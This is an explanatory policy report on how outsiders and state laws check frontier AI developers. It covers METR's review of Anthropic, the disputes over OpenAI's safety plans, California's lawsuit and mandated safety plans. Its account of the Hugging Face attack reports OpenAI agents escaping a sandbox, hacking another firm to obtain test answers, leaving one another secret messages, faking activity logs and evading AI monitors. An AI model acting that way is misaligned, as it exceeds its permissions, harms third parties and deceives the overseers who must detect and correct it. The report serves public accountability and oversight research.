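Anthropic voluntarily gave METR unusually deep access to the company. In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

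METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

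METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an outsider with access can learn details the public version leaves out. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low.

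METR has also rejected Anthropic's reasoning, finding in May that the same section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was that the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

The public had to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue, but it could also help a competitor.

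In late November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to provide the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Confidential disclosure to a public authority would let someone else check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

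### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

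The assessment raised further concerns. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

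METR's criticism of two risk reports is evidence that it does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But Gyges is right about authority, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff ongoing access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them now work in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

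Unlike METR, an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see the evidence. However, the law only requires her to determine whether the developer complied, while METR could assess whether the developer's conclusions were right. The two kinds of check complement each other, because an auditor could confirm that a company carried out its staff survey without noticing that the survey proved little.

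Evaluators can also test a safeguard by attacking it. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

### Are there enough experts?

The number of auditors that Illinois needs is small. METR's assessment took about

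2.5 × 11 = 27.5

weeks of one person's work to examine one question. If a full audit took five times as long, it would occupy about three people for a year. Ten developers would need about 30 people between them. Accountants could do some of this, such as checking that a test took place on the promised date, but judging whether the staff ran the test properly takes a specialist.

Specialists are scarce, and many have links to the companies they would audit. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify potential auditors before 2028.

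The authorities that receive the developers' reports need experts too:

| Place | Main authority | Relevant experience | Staff and money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Disaster response; litigation | The law creates no dedicated AI office |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Examining banks and insurers | Developers share the office's costs |
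| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general | Disasters and nuclear safety | Developers share the agency's costs |
| EU | AI Office | Evaluating AI models | 36 people in the evaluation unit, plus outside experts |

The EU is well ahead in technical expertise. New York's department is used to examining private companies' records, which may at first help it more than knowledge of AI would. Illinois's agency has experience monitoring nuclear reactors, where accidents are rare and potentially catastrophic, but its staff can't necessarily judge a test of an AI model.

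The state authorities will have little to read. If ten developers each send a summary of internal risks every three months, an agency will receive 40 a year, fewer than one a week. It will be harder to tell when a well-written summary is wrong. Money need not be an obstacle in Illinois. If ten developers split the $3.6 million annual cost of a team of twelve, each would pay $360,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company that qualifies.

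Hiring will be harder, because the authorities compete with AI companies for the same few people. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement California's law, concludes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier proposed private oversight bodies, now works at OpenAI.

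Authorities can use outside experts instead, but they tend to turn to the same ones. METR gives the EU's AI Office technical help and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It also relies on AI companies for access to their models. An official who wants a second opinion on METR's work at Anthropic may therefore find few people who are both qualified and independent.

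## What has happened when someone tried to enforce an AI firm's plan?

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty against an AI developer for breaking its published plan. In February and again in September, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its plans, and the company denied it both times. California sued OpenAI in November, after the company's agents broke into another firm's computers, but under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

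### A coding model and an ambiguous clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after California's law took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published the separate plan required by the law, so the Midas Project held the company to the Preparedness Framework.

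The clause at issue in OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

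Under both readings, a high-risk model that is also autonomous must have the safeguards. The readings differ over high-risk models that are not autonomous, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. To win a penalty, California's attorney general would therefore have to prove either that the clause covers every high-risk model or that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, thought the documents clearly supported the Midas Project's reading. A court might still hesitate to fine a company over a sentence that reasonable people read differently. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, and treating a safety plan the same way would help the state, because the company writes the plan. But courts are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, and the state punishes breaches of a safety plan.

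Autonomy would be no easier to prove. Nolan reports that OpenAI has no definitive test for it and relies on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the attorney general cannot use a benchmark to show that the company broke its plan unless the plan sets a score that counts as long-range autonomy.

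Because OpenAI's clause is ambiguous, the attorney general would need expert witnesses to prove a violation. If the plan had required three named safeguards for every model rated "high" for cybersecurity, he would need only the rating, the release date and the records of the safeguards. The ambiguity would also help OpenAI defend itself against a charge of misleading the public, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

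The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the clause before the release. If OpenAI had changed the plan materially, it would have had to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI instead presented its statement as a clarification of what the plan already meant, and so avoided justifying a change.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the Midas Project could do little more than publicise its complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

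### The missing risk tiers

By September OpenAI had a plan written specifically for the law, the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it to a risk tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done so for any major model since publishing the plan in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

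OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices fit the requirements of particular laws.

That addresses only part of the allegation. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so the older evaluations cannot replace the missing tier. California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model evading its developer's control, if the potential harm is large enough.

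The promise to assign tiers is much easier to check than the February clause, because OpenAI either assigned them or did not. The company might argue that it had assigned them internally and never promised to publish them. The attorney general could reply that the law itself requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. He could also subpoena the original assessments and see when staff wrote them.

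OpenAI's plan sets no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, so the company could say in its defence that it had not firmly promised to apply tiers to those risks. It would find this harder to argue about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Midas Project based both allegations on comparisons of documents that OpenAI had published. California's requirement to publish plans and model reports helps outsiders make such comparisons, but they could not have learned from the same documents whether OpenAI ran its tests properly.

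### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

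California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Applying the statute's definition shows why:

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because there were no reported casualties |
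| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No, for the same reason |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack is based on the law's deception clause. METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case that it did, because hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack without human direction. But the developer makes this judgement first, and the state's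 officials did not dispute OpenAI's.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible when an outsider hacks an AI company, but in this case the company's own models did the hacking. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their models, and the law did not cover those either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

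The public knows about the attack largely because OpenAI disclosed it and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. OpenAI restricted their investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, concluded that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and he believes it would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Wiener gave up both requirements to get SB 53 passed. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but he has a point about audits, since an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May. A shutdown switch would have helped less, because nobody could have used it until OpenAI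 noticed the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI asked for such an update on 21 August. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the bill. It had also sent the state a letter that recommended avoiding requirements that duplicated those of other democratic governments (OpenAI, 2025).

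OpenAI now wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports.

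Better monitoring would address a real failure, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But unless legislators also lowered the reporting threshold, a developer could detect the next attack within minutes and still not have to tell the state. OpenAI's definition is also narrow, and might not cover an agent that took over a public website without reaching any confidential data.

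The amendment would also have to define adequate monitoring. METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the law only required "monitoring", a developer could comply by using a system that its models had already learned to evade.

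Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, suspects the changes would protect OpenAI from competition. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that newer companies would struggle to afford the extra staff and technology. He accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. However, the law's planning duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the new duties had the same threshold, they would spare most start-ups.

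### Fifteen states without a frontier AI law

Other states acted without waiting for legislation. In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show such tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

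The group did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. A letter cannot force a company to do anything, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Attorneys general can therefore start investigating an AI developer without a law about AI plans, but they will not have a plan written for their own state to compare with the company's conduct.

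### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November, he sued both the business, OpenAI Group, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models it knew were dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored such tests constantly, but it allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies.

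OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

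No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). If other companies have similar incidents, that may be a reason to investigate them too, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

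The suit may help the state learn more about what happened. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. OpenAI can still argue that some of its records are privileged or too sensitive to disclose.

### Does the suit enforce the safety plan?

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the state as saying it sued to enforce consumer protection laws and end a public nuisance. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the amount under the unfair competition law, not SB 53.

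SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a prosecutor can use a breach of another statute to prove one. The caption alone does not show whether Bonta is relying on SB 53 this way.

The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles a charge under SB 53, but the law's penalty for breaking a plan would apply only if those policies were part of the plan the law makes binding. If they were not, the state could still argue that the company misled people who believed its public assurances.

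Under SB 53, Bonta would also have to show which promise OpenAI broke. OpenAI's safety plan under that law is vague about safeguards and acceptable risk, so he might face the same kind of argument over wording as in the February case. The older laws let him avoid that argument, but a court will have to decide what safeguards OpenAI should have had.

### What the older laws can reach

| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
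|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Breaking the company's plan or one of the statute's own duties | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices; interference with rights the public shares |
| Size of harm | Plans have to address only catastrophic risks | No catastrophic minimum |
| Orders to stop | None | A court can order a company to end a practice or remove a nuisance |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of money or profits gained improperly |

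The older laws cover harms much smaller than a catastrophe and safeguards a company never promised. For example, if a developer's plan says nothing about isolating its test environments, testing a hacking model on an internet-connected computer would not violate the plan. A court could still find the practice unfair, or order the company to stop because it endangered the public.

They can also cover a wider range of misleading statements than SB 53, which bans only those about catastrophic risk and compliance with the plan. Under the unfair competition law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whatever the company intended.

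The size of the penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × 2,500 = 400,000 dollars,

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

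Public nuisance is the less certain of the two claims. Courts developed it for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and disagree about how far it extends to modern businesses. A California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. Bonta can argue that OpenAI's case is closer to pollution because the danger came from the company's own operations and reached people who had never used its products.

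California has another source of influence over OpenAI that it may not have over other developers. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, California Attorney General Bonta's office was able to negotiate concessions when the company restructured in 2025. These were intended to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their proper purpose and prioritize safety, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

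### Why nobody has paid a penalty yet

The lack of penalties under SB 53 is only weak evidence about how well companies follow their plans. By early December the law had been in force for eleven months, and the attorney general does not normally disclose investigations. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the EU's AI Office was still examining OpenAI's answers about the same attack. Bonta may still bring a case over the missing risk tiers, where the promise is relatively clear.

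The published plans can also help enforce the older laws. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, the state has to compare what the company said about its safeguards with what it did, and SB 53 makes every large developer put such statements in writing. A promise too vague to support a penalty under SB 53 might still mislead customers about how carefully a company tests its models. Developers' lawyers may respond by making the next version of the plan even vaguer.

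## Do mandated plans lead to binding safety standards or take their place?

Laws that require safety plans have sometimes led to binding standards, usually after a disaster or years of evidence that firms' own judgement was unreliable. California now makes refineries remove hazards that they once only had to study, and bank regulators have set a minimum for banks' own estimates of risk. But American meat plants have had compulsory hazard plans since the 1990s, and the government still cannot close one just for failing a *Salmonella* test. State legislators dropped the safety standards from their early AI bills but kept the requirement to write plans. Some federal proposals from 2026 would bring standards back.

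### What each view predicts

If mandated plans lead to binding standards, we would expect officials who read the plans to learn which tests and safeguards work and then make the best ones compulsory. We would also expect the standards to draw on what officials learned from the plans, and the agencies that receive the plans to be among those asking for standards.

If plans take the place of binding standards, they should weaken demand for stronger rules. Legislators would point to existing plans when rejecting standards, courts and officials would accept a plan as proof of safety, and the duty to plan would remain the main rule even after serious failures.

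A standard that follows a disaster is weak evidence for either view, because the disaster might have produced it whether or not firms had plans.

### How plans could teach regulators

After vetoing California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". In a 2026 study that develops the idea, Singer and colleagues start from a dilemma: a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

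Singer and colleagues' answer is to use the law to produce the evidence. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so they choose how to manage the risks and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check what they say. Singer and colleagues write that the United States should not stop at SB 53 in governing advanced AI.

Suppose seven developers test their models for hacking ability on simulated networks, and three use written questions. Over the next two years, several models that did badly on the written questions turn out to be good at breaking into real networks, while the simulation results predict this ability well. A regulator could then require simulations with some confidence, whereas in the first year she would have been guessing.

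For mandated plans to lead to binding standards, developers must describe their tests precisely enough to compare, an official must read the results, and someone must have the power to make rules based on them. No California agency has that power, so the legislature would have to pass each rule, while New York's new office can make rules on its own.

### How courts come to accept paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how procedures can take the place of results in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not spell out how employers had to comply. Personnel departments filled the gap with written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. As these became common, lawyers began to argue about them in court, and judges came to treat them as signs of a fair employer, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman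 called this "legal endogeneity", because the firms a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated from the mere existence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. This was most likely when the person suing had little power, or when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly.

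The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies respond to vague privacy laws by appointing privacy officers, training staff and filling in impact assessments. Waldman argues that regulators and courts may accept these as compliance, even if engineers keep designing products that collect as much data as before.

Facebook's history shows how this can happen. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, it had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The report covered a period in which Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but only after a public scandal.

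AI seems vulnerable to the same problem, since a judge who cannot tell whether a model is safe may rely on a long plan and a favourable audit. Suppose a hospital sues the company with the hacking model after an attack, and the company shows that it followed its plan and its auditor agrees. If the judge has no other measure of reasonable care, she may well decide that following the plan was enough. Legislatures can also write such deference into law, as Colorado did when it gave companies a defence based partly on following a management standard.

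Officials have not deferred to AI developers' plans so far. California sued OpenAI even though the company had a plan, and the European Commission is questioning two companies that signed its code. But both actions followed break-ins that the companies had disclosed, so they don't show whether officials will look beyond the documents when a failure is harder to see.

### A limit on *Salmonella* that lost its force

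The 1996 meat rule required hazard plans and also set limits on *Salmonella*. For ground beef, the bacteria could be present in no more than 7.5 per cent of samples, the national rate before the rule. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground meat it bought from slaughterhouses, failed three rounds of tests. In the first round, 47 per cent of its samples contained the bacteria. The Department of Agriculture moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have shut the plant, and the company sued.

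A federal appeals court ruled for the company in *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001). The statute let the department act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions, but a failed test did not show that the plant was dirty, because *Salmonella* could already be in the meat when it arrived. The department kept testing and could still treat bad results as a reason to re-examine a plant's hazard plan, but it could no longer close a plant just for exceeding the limit.

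The duty to plan thus remained in force after the standard lost its main sanction. The judges read an old statute narrowly, and Congress did not rewrite it. Because the judges did not treat the hazard plan as proof that the beef was safe, this was not the kind of deference Edelman described.

In August 2024 the department tried again with poultry, proposing to ban the sale of raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts and ground poultry that contained at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram and any trace of the types most dangerous to people. The proposal drew on years of government test results, as the stepping-stone view predicts. The department withdrew it in April 2025, citing objections to the proposal's legal authority, scientific basis and cost.

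Meat plants do face one strict limit. In 1994, after contaminated hamburgers killed several children, the department banned the sale of ground beef containing the *E. coli* strain responsible. The ban came two years before the department required hazard plans, which shows that a sufficiently alarmed government can set a standard without first learning from firms' plans.

### Refineries and banks

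California's 2017 refinery rule is a clearer case of a planning law that grew stricter. In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured and caught fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. In earlier years, Chevron's staff had recommended inspecting such pipes more closely or using better materials for them, but the company had not acted in time.

The new rule kept the process hazard analysis and added requirements for how a refinery must act on the results. Engineers must first look for ways to eliminate a hazard, and use alarms and procedures only for the risk that remains. Managers can reject a recommendation as infeasible, but not because of cost alone. A refinery with a corroding pipe might decide under the federal rule to inspect it more often, but in California it would have to replace the pipe with a resistant alloy or justify in writing why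 it could not.

The earlier planning duty probably helped. Investigators could compare what Chevron's staff had recommended with what the company did, which showed that the rules lacked a duty to act. But the change came only after a fire, 25 years after the federal rule, and it applies only to refineries in one state. The Texas City explosion led to no similar federal duty, and the EPA has proposed to end its 2024 requirement on safer technology for existing plants.

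Banking offers a better example of regulators learning from firms' own work. German banks' own risk models had underestimated defaults, and regulators elsewhere found that banks' models gave very different answers for similar loans. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor. A bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs, below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules produce. If those rules require 80,000 euros of capital, the floor is

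0.725 × 80,000 = 58,000 euros,

even if the bank's models suggest 40,000. The calculation applies to the bank's loans as a whole, not to each one. The EU is phasing the floor in by 2030.

Banks still do their own analysis, but regulators no longer rely on it alone. AI regulators would find it hard to do the same, because there is no standard formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois's audits

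The first major American bill on frontier AI combined a mandated plan with a safety standard. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol with protections that met a duty of reasonable care. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as cyberattacks. Developers also had to be able to shut the model down completely.

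"Unreasonable risk" is vague, but it would have given the attorney general grounds to challenge a weak plan. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks gives the AI Office similar grounds. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to large, expensive models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability. The table separates checks on a developer's plan from safety standards for its models.

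| Bill | Checks on the plan | Standard for safety |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Yearly independent audits | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; a way to shut the model down |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publication; penalties for breaking the plan | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | Publication; penalties | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
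| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | As in California, plus a state office that can make rules | None |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | As in California, plus yearly independent audits | None |

Since SB 53, each new law has added some check on plans, but none has restored the standard. Michigan's pending bill would require outside audits, as Illinois does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan no longer include the shutdown duty. It concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

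A planning law cannot have made the standard in SB 1047 seem unnecessary, because Newsom vetoed the bill before any state required AI developers to have a plan. The companies' voluntary plans might have had that effect. It is at least as likely that the standard lacked enough support, and that California would have had no frontier AI law at all without the compromise on plans. New York looks more like a case of plans replacing a standard, because its legislature passed a standard and then dropped it to match California's planning law.

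### Which federal proposals set a minimum?

The federal proposals of 2026 borrow heavily from these state laws. They differ most on whether a developer's plan must achieve any specific result.

| Proposal | Is there a minimum? | Who would judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Possibly, if the Commerce Department sets one | Licensed private auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal standard | Private verification bodies |
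| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | The government must approve each advanced model | A federal regulator, using private verification bodies |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Yes, for models | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Pre-release assessment, with the liability standard left open | Private assessors, alongside a federal agency |
| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | Yes, for plans | Government examiners |

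Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would make large developers write, follow and publish a framework much like California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, licensed auditors would also assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Illinois's auditors will not have to make that assessment. The first audit would be due within a year and further ones every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

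In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) sees the Commerce Department's power to set the "minimum quality" of frameworks as the draft's most valuable feature. He argues that the department would be able to make xAI expand its bare framework, which California has no realistic way to do. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, so that it could build the expertise that the stepping-stone view depends on.

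But Bullock says it is unclear whether CAISI could act against a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate, although it could penalise one that refused to hire an auditor or withheld its records. The agency might try to give itself that power by making rules. Bullock expects courts to be sceptical, and in *Supreme Beef* a court struck down a safety limit that the statute did not clearly support.

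The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. Obernolte introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying a suspension would have carried fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Such an emergency power can stop a dangerous model without setting a standard for other models. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still has no binding federal safety standards.

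Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator who approves or refuses models has to decide how safe a model must be, so some minimum standard would emerge. If the regulator never wrote it down, developers would have to infer it from the regulator's decisions.

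The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Developers would still need safety frameworks, but their models would also have to meet government standards, and officials would test the models before developers used them internally or sold them. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. The bill's main weakness is that most measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, its standards would not apply until July 2028.

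OpenAI's blueprint relies on assessments of new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, argues that this requirement will bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. It suggests the government could test models itself, because there are only about five leading laboratories. The blueprint also says developers should be liable for severe harm, but it states this only as a principle. Until someone writes a standard, developers will not know what they must achieve to avoid liability.

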